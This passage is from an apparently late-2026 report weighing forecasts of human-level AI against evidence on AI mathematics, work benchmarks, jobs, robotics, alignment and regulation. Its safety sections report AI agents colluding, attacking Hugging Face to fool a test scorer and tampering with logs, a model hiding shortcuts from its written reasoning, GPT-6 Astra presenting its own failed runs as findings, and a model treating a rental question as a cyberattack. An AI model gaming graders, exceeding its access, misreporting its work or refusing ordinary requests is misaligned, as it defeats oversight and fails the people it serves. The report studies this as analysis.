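Patel moved further from the sceptics in the two months after that conversation. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. A reader called Jim objected that he used AI every day in a real job and saw no sign of this. Patel largely accepted this observation, saying that information technology is about 1% of the economy and well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. He added that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical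 problems but can't do the work of his video editor. He doesn't think this counts against his forecast, because GPT-6 is also better than GPT-3 at practically everything.

Jim's experience is therefore compatible with rapid progress inside AI companies, but it is relevant to how soon everyone else would notice. Patel's argument depends on the gains from automated research spreading to ordinary jobs within about a year. The gap Millidge describes between training and the real world is the most direct reason to think they might not.

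The three researchers also guessed when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. The Chinese journalist 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that Schulman and Millidge expected this within about two years, while O'Neill said five to ten. O'Neill thought the bottleneck was his own ability to absorb results and decide what to try next. Two months later, Cotra estimated that Anthropic might already have reached that level. Her estimate is uncertain, and O'Neill may have had a stricter standard in mind, but it suggests that the human bottleneck is less limiting than he thought. Millidge thought that if 2035 turned out to be ordinary, the most likely cause would be drastic regulation rather than a technical barrier.

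## Whether strong test results carry over to ordinary work

AI has to be able to do ordinary jobs to meet most definitions of human-level AI, even if it speeds up AI research. In November 2026, AI helped prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, while Americans were filing for unemployment benefits at the slowest pace on record. Some people think AI's achievements haven't had more effect on employment because firms are slow to use what it can already do, and others think it's because tests leave out much of what a job requires. Both are partly right, but the second explanation accounts for more of the gap so far.

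### What AI proved in 2026

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The problem had been open since 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

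The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to read it. The organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence" in it.

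A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Nobody had proved either statement before, so the models can't have memorised the proofs.

AI has also improved quickly at some complicated games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

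### Why jobs are harder to train for

In mathematics, a proof checker can mark huge numbers of practice attempts during reinforcement learning without human help. Nobody has an equally cheap and reliable way to mark a marketing plan, so a company that wants to train AI on marketing has to pay people or rely on another AI to judge the results.

A mathematical problem also comes with everything needed to understand it. An office worker who is told to "update the slides for Thursday" has to know which slides, who will see them and what the manager disliked last time. Clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft.

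Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 into an enjoyable website. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He thinks the finished site would have taken people months. He calls such models "Jagged AGI" because they match experts at many computer tasks but fall well short in parts of those tasks.

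Jobs also reward learning over months, and today's models are still weak at this. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to measure whether models learn from experience, and found that they struggle to do so.

Finally, someone has to take responsibility for mistakes. A mathematician can try AI on a hundred problems and publish the one proof that works, because the failures waste only computing power, but an accountant has to get every tax return right. AI can therefore be extremely valuable in mathematics while it is still unreliable, but in many jobs avoiding serious mistakes matters more than occasionally doing excellent work.

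### Tests that resemble paid work

Programming work can often be checked automatically, but code that passes the checks isn't always good enough to use. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software, and automated tests check the results. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the software reviewed fixes that had passed and would have rejected about half. A model that scored 60% might therefore have produced acceptable fixes for only about 30% of the faults. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR doesn't regard the gap between passing tests and being accepted as a fundamental limit, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

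The coding company Cognition has since built a test, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models have shown they can write correct code, and that the question now is whether they can write good code. Anthropic reported in November that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison. That is a modest score, given that companies have trained AI more intensively on programming than on almost any other work.

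Other tests cover different kinds of office and freelance work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them in February:

| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best AI score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, with many irrelevant files to search | 2 hours | 30% |
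| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects, mostly visual | 29 hours | 4% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score an AI by the share of tasks on which human judges rated its work at least as good as a professional's. APEX-Agents uses an AI judge with a checklist, so its scores aren't strictly comparable. All three are meant to measure valuable work, but how ready a model seems for a job depends heavily on which one someone cites. Brand and Burnham think even a perfect score on all three would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because each task is clearly defined at the start and nobody asks for changes.

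The Remote Labor Index is arguably the most realistic test, because clients paid for the original projects. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. About eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The test has 240 projects, so the number completed rose from 6 to 38. Some of the increase probably came from a better setup, which gave each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts.

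The centre also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI is still poor at using 3D software. This weakness also makes it hard to train AI for such work, because companies can't use AI to mark millions of practice attempts if it can't tell good work from bad.

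Freelance projects that take people longer are no harder for AI. Models could finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that take far less time, such as transcribing music. So METR's 27-hour time horizon applies to the kinds of task METR tested, and doesn't mean that AI can do half of all jobs that take a person three days.

Before the November test that Hong reported, Epoch AI had given six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment that gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures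 as a key finding about the models.

AI work that has to be checked can still save time. Suppose a report takes three hours to write and 45 minutes to check. If AI writes the first draft instantly and a third of its drafts have to be redone from scratch, the average report takes an hour and 45 minutes of human time. The worker is 1.7 times as productive, but the firm still needs her. It can do without her only when the drafts are so reliable that nobody has to check them, so a small final improvement in AI could affect jobs much more than all the earlier improvements did.

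Epoch AI has already seen strong test results carry over to its own work on a small scale. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making.

### Robots are improving fast but are still slow

HLMI and the full automation of labour both require physical work, and Metaculus's conditions include a robotics test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August, but then improved sharply.

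The two best systems are now large language models, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. This is evidence that physical skill won't need a completely different kind of AI, though Moravec's paradox can seem to suggest it will.

Playground's headline figure, a more than ninefold gain in three months, measures a system's odds of beating π0, an older robot-control model. At the latest odds of 104 to 1, the leader would win about 99% of the time, and at a ninth of those odds it would win about 92%. The gain therefore doesn't mean that robots can do nine times as much useful work as they could in August.

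They are also slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground projects that, if the pace since September holds, the best system will within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, in minutes and for about $12 each. For a ten-minute task, that would be $72 an hour, which is more than most manual workers earn. AI Impacts' definitions require machines to be cheaper than people, so even a system that matched this forecast would not yet meet them. Playground also sells robot evaluations, and three months is a short time to measure a trend.

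### Jobs, profits and productivity

Companies have blamed AI for very few layoffs so far. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*), so companies attribute around 0.3% of layoffs to AI.

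The monthly figures also vary widely. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 in May but only 1,265 in October. These counts are an unreliable measure of what AI can do, because employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or let a team shrink without announcing anything. Goldman's model, which doesn't rely on what employers say, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Construction jobs linked to data centres have risen 319,000 above their usual trend since 2022, though that work will end when the buildings are finished.

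Young workers may be an exception. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) found that employment trends were correlated with using AI to automate tasks, but not with using it to help people do them.

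A loss on that scale would barely appear in national figures. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford lab's sample, so even if all of them worked in jobs exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall would be only 1.4% of total employment. As of May 2026, seven of the lab's 12 broader indicators showed no evidence that AI was transforming the economy.

AI adoption is wider than the layoffs suggest, but uneven. The Census Bureau found that 25% of US workplaces use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

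Productivity has grown quickly, though AI may not be the reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020, with no increase in hours worked. This might explain why job growth was weak while the economy grew at a 4.3% rate, according to Mutikani's *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Workers' share of output also fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, as one would expect if machines were replacing labour.

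But quarterly productivity figures are volatile. The first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%:

| Period | Annual growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The past year is clearly better than the 2010s but hardly better than the average since 2019, and AI agents were too weak to do office work for much of that period. AI could be preventing a slowdown, though these figures can't show that. Building data centres also adds to output, whether or not anyone uses AI productively. Spending on AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP.

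### Slow adoption or missing skills

People who expect slow adoption point to history, including the decades that factories took to reorganise around electric motors. Goldman's economists see reason to expect sudden job losses later, because companies have tended to delay layoffs caused by automation until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. The writer Richard Hanania suggests that managers also keep people for reasons that have little to do with output, such as having somebody to share the blame when things go wrong.

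In the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's experiment, researchers gave AI the work directly, without cautious managers, regulations or the cost of reorganising a firm. The best models still failed most projects, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. Firms that kept their designers and researchers in 2026 were mostly right about what AI could do.

Rising scores on realistic work also count against the idea that tests miss what matters. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months. If AI lacked something that current methods can't supply, its scores on such work should have stayed low while its mathematics improved. In February, for *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, but he didn't expect it to still fail them all by the end of the decade.

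A rough projection shows how soon slow adoption could become the main explanation. On the Remote Labor Index, AI went from about 1 success for every 39 failures to about 1 for every 5, a sevenfold rise in the odds of success. If the odds keep rising at that pace, AI will complete half of the projects by early 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. The projection rests on only two data points, and better setups can't keep raising the score forever, so these dates could easily be off by years.

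The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Main cause of the gap | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | AI does most freelance projects and routine office tasks to a professional standard. Unemployment stays low unless there is a recession. | Firms have reorganised and hire far fewer people for this work. Productivity grows well above its long-run 2.2%. |
| Missing skills | AI passes almost every test with checkable answers but still fails many realistic projects. People check most of its work. | Most firms use AI, mainly as an assistant. Jobs change more than they disappear, and productivity grows at about its usual rate. |

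Goldman's economists expect AI to have a larger effect on jobs after 2027 and eventually to displace up to 9% of workers, which is consistent with slow adoption. In May 2025, Amodei made a much more extreme prediction, that unemployment would reach 10–20% within one to five years. For that to happen by May 2030, AI would have to acquire the missing skills and firms would have to adopt it far faster than they have so far.

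Slow adoption would delay layoffs and economic growth but not human-level AI itself, whereas missing skills would delay all three. So anyone who cites low unemployment as evidence that human-level AI is far away has to show that AI can't do the jobs. The realistic work tests are much better evidence of what AI can do than the unemployment rate is.

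## Whether safety methods and governments are keeping pace

People who agree about when human-level AI will arrive can still expect opposite outcomes by 2035. Most optimists assume either that researchers will learn how to make far more capable AI do what people intend, or that companies and governments will slow AI development until researchers have learned how. Pessimists tend to doubt that either will happen.

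### What well-behaved models show

Today's models mostly seem nice, which Erdil finds more reassuring than Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo told Patel that unless companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years, though he doesn't think it's likely that everyone will be dead by then.

The disagreement is partly about how likely today's models would be to behave well if current methods were going to fail later. Suppose someone starts out thinking that current methods have a 50% chance of producing a safe superintelligence. She thinks today's models had a 90% chance of behaving well if the methods will succeed, and a 30% chance if they won't. Seeing them behave well should then raise her estimate from 50% to 75%. But if she thinks weak models would probably behave well anyway, because people can still correct them, she might replace the 30% with 70%,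 and her estimate should then rise only to 56%.

The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes the hopeful case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He observes that models have only got better at following their developers' intentions as companies have trained them harder and harder, despite an old worry that training AI hard on an imperfect measure of what people want would make it value things that people don't. He also finds that it is very difficult to make the models dishonest or evil. *Is friendly AI an attractor?* summarises his view that this could lead to each generation of AI helping to align the next, all the way to superintelligence.

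One experiment gives this view some support. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write flawed code, and the models also began to declare themselves Nazis. If bad traits come together, good ones might too, so a company wouldn't have to teach each of them separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discuss the result on the book's website in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They call it a minor positive sign. They doubt that such a model has learned real goodness, and they think an imitation good enough for a chatbot could still be disastrous in a superintelligence reshaping the world.

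Researchers disagree about how well today's models behave. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that models cheat on tasks and often don't mention it, even to a user who would obviously want to know. It also argues that the apparent quality of their work is improving faster than its actual quality, especially where the work is hard to check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

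### Training an AI that people can't check

In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving explains why AI models' good behaviour might not last. He was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now works on aligning superintelligence at Resolution, which he co-founded. He counts current models' behaviour as a little positive evidence. But all of that evidence comes from training in which people can still judge the results, and he thinks things could change suddenly once people no longer can.

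He compares this to the board game Go. A program that trains only against one weak opponent soon learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses badly to a strong one. People judging a superintelligence's work would be like the weak opponent. The AI could learn to satisfy them without learning to do what they want.

Irving saw a small example at DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they later trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems. Irving thinks better models may generalise better, but he wouldn't rely on it. Anthropic's Fable recently treated his question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

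Another reassuring argument, from the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, is that companies mostly train models on tasks that take a week or at most a month, so the models won't learn to pursue a takeover that takes years. Irving thinks this is completely wrong. He argues that a model could still complete a project that takes years by writing a long plan in a week, carrying out each part in another week and correcting its mistakes along the way.

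AI companies hope to deal with the problem through scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI. For example, two models might argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. This works if the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win by making an argument so long and complicated that nobody, including them, could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere. Irving says researchers still have no good solution.

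Irving is nevertheless much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In their 90-minute debate in August 2026 (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them, and Irving held up his hand to show strong disagreement. But Irving is less hopeful than the companies, which combine training in good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring. He thinks this combination could work, though nobody has a strong argument that it will. He and Amodei have disagreed about this since 2018 or 2019, when Amodei already expected that a model trained on good behaviour would stay good as it grew.

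Joe Carlsmith describes the difficulty more exactly in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). An AI has to behave well even when it could go rogue and succeed. People can't safely test this directly, because an AI that failed the test might take over, so they have to infer it from how the AI behaves when it couldn't succeed. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues that even an AI with alien motivations could follow instructions safely where it matters.

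Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He could still think that success is more likely than failure overall. If three approaches each had a 40% chance and succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would work. But they might all fail for the same reason, such as people's inability to judge the results, and companies would need to know which one had worked. Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations. After that, the hope is that AIs will solve the problem themselves during an intelligence explosion. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed.

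### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides new evidence. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which it had accidentally made impossible. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, most of them about ways to cheat. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

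These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not assess how well the company's safeguards worked. The agents' written reasoning identified the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those active at the time joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some tampered with records of their actions.

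Some details of the incident are somewhat reassuring. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since they were trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release.

Ajeya Cotra was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares the attack with the known cases from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. She feels that the attack went more than half of the way from those cases to a full AI takeover, though this is only an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. She forecasts that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside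 an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's research. She also fears that there may not be another warning this clear, because agents that set out to fool people would be better at hiding what they did.

The incident counts against Garriga-Alonso's argument. The investigators call the main model "highly persistent", and its persistence led it away from what its developers intended. The incident also suggests that the agents' lack of interest in power is less reassuring than it sounds. Irving argues that a good planner will gather resources and protect itself whatever its goal, because both are almost always useful. The agents at OpenAI acquired allies, credentials and access to other companies' computers just to get a better score.

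The investigators could work out the agents' motives because the models reason in writing before they act. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* also depends on people being able to read an AI's reasoning. But training can easily make that reasoning unreliable. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described an accident in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant only for a model's actions, was also applied to its written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which would have looked like an improvement to someone reading its reasoning, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

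Google noticed the problem and cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. These results are useful, but they concern models whose reasoning people can still read and whose work people can still mostly check.

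### Who could slow down

If safety methods fall behind, people would need a way to slow AI development. Irving says the extra time might let companies use training methods that keep AI aligned. These may be slower than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten. No company could use them in an all-out race, but one might be able to if all its rivals paused for a few months.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than people can understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier ...". It asked only for the ability to slow down and did not call for a slowdown. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and John Schulman of Thinking Machines. Schulman wanted companies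 to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

Two months later, some of them went further. Over the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, as Martin describes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, who used to review foreign investments for the US Treasury, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage.

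In a true prisoner's dilemma, that assurance wouldn't help, because each company would do best by racing whatever its rivals did. Only punishment would stop it. But if the company leaders really believe that racing could kill everyone, each should prefer to slow down as long as the others do too. They would then mostly need a way to check on each other, which is close to what the employees asked for. Which description fits depends on how sincerely the leaders hold that belief.

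There are reasons to doubt the labs' calls for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Even a sincere company would face pressure from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's share sale.

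Competition with China is the other main reason to expect no restraint. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Christiano argues that racing may not keep America ahead. He thinks AI companies' security is so weak that China could steal a superintelligence, or the methods for building one. It would then be too late to slow down, even if the models were clearly going wrong. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them.

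Irving would slow AI development now, and thinks the ideal time to do so has passed. He guesses that agreement among fewer than ten people would be enough: the heads of the leading companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps a few people in China. A company that slowed down alone might bring the rest closer to agreeing. He says company leaders don't want to hear this, and calls their insistence on acting only together "very convenient". He isn't too worried about the economic cost, because firms could spend ten years learning to make better use of the models they already have.

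### Restraint after incidents

OpenAI has already paused some of its work twice without waiting for its rivals:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents begin using unauthorised message boards during training |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gains limited internet access |

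These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work after an incident, even as it prepares to go public. But both pauses came from one company, and the longer lasted two weeks. The September pause lasted about a tenth of the time METR's time horizons take to double, and OpenAI released a major model between the two pauses.

OpenAI was also slow to react. About three months passed between the first unauthorised messages and the first pause, almost long enough for time horizons to double. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) complains that OpenAI did not begin to admit what had happened until the end of July, and that outsiders learned only in August how bad it was. The September incident showed that the first fixes had not been enough.

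The second round went further. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. These measures should make a repeat of July less likely, though the emergency stop works only if somebody notices that something is wrong. Researchers also told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

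### What governments have done

The American government has changed its tone on AI more than its policy. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, President Donald Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation". The Federal Trade Commission has used its existing consumer protection powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly including some about safety incidents.

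The European Union has more formal power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, so their maximum fines would total about $3 billion. That is small compared with what AI companies spend on data centres, so the threat of losing European customers probably matters more.

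Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can regulate the models that companies sell but not the unreleased models they test, which have caused the most alarming incident so far.

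The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what the world would look like in 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. More than 80% expected a patchwork of different rules around the world, and 75% expected companies and other non-state groups to gain leverage over governments. Almost 70% thought AI companies would be the most powerful of those groups. The experts considered an agreement between America and China the most likely route to binding rules, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that China won't pause.

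More than 70% also said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The events of 2026 partly support this view. One attack, which caused no known deaths, helped lead to pauses at OpenAI, public calls from rival companies for restraint, and closer attention from European regulators. But it did not produce a binding limit on the speed of AI development. A worse accident might, if people discover it in time and can still control the systems involved.

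The experts were almost evenly split on how many groups would be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035, with 46% expecting only a few organisations and 54% expecting dozens of countries and other groups. The number could decide whether any agreement would work. Irving's list of fewer than ten people makes sense only if a few organisations can build it. If cheaper chips and better methods let dozens of groups build advanced AI, an agreement would have to include many more people, and each new member would make cheating harder to detect.

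## How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as saying that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

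Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. AI has improved faster since early 2025 than almost any group expected, which seems to favour the people who predict the earliest dates for human-level AI. But most of the forecasts that can be checked so far are about test scores and revenue, not human-level AI.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He is on the LEAP panel, so he could score his own answers as well as other people's. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

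| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
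| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but he still expected much slower progress than occurred. He gives two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores almost nothing can be much closer to solved than it looks.

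His only forecast that may prove too high is for revenue. He expected the leading AI companies to be making $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Language models did significantly better than participants had expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. They usually forecast politics and economics, where it is often wise to assume that things will stay roughly the same. That assumption probably makes their forecasts less accurate in a field where some measures double several times a year.

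Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher thought AI would take about 30 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those problems less than two years later, in September 2026, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

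Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who got this right. He predicted in 2025 that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within about a year, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

A median of 2054 still allows for an early success, and a single surprise can't prove that the researchers' probabilities were unreasonable. But their answer is hard to reconcile with the previous survey, in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the date by which machines could do every task, including mathematics. Some of the difference may come from how AI Impacts pools the answers, but respondents also don't seem to have had a consistent picture of the future.

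### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

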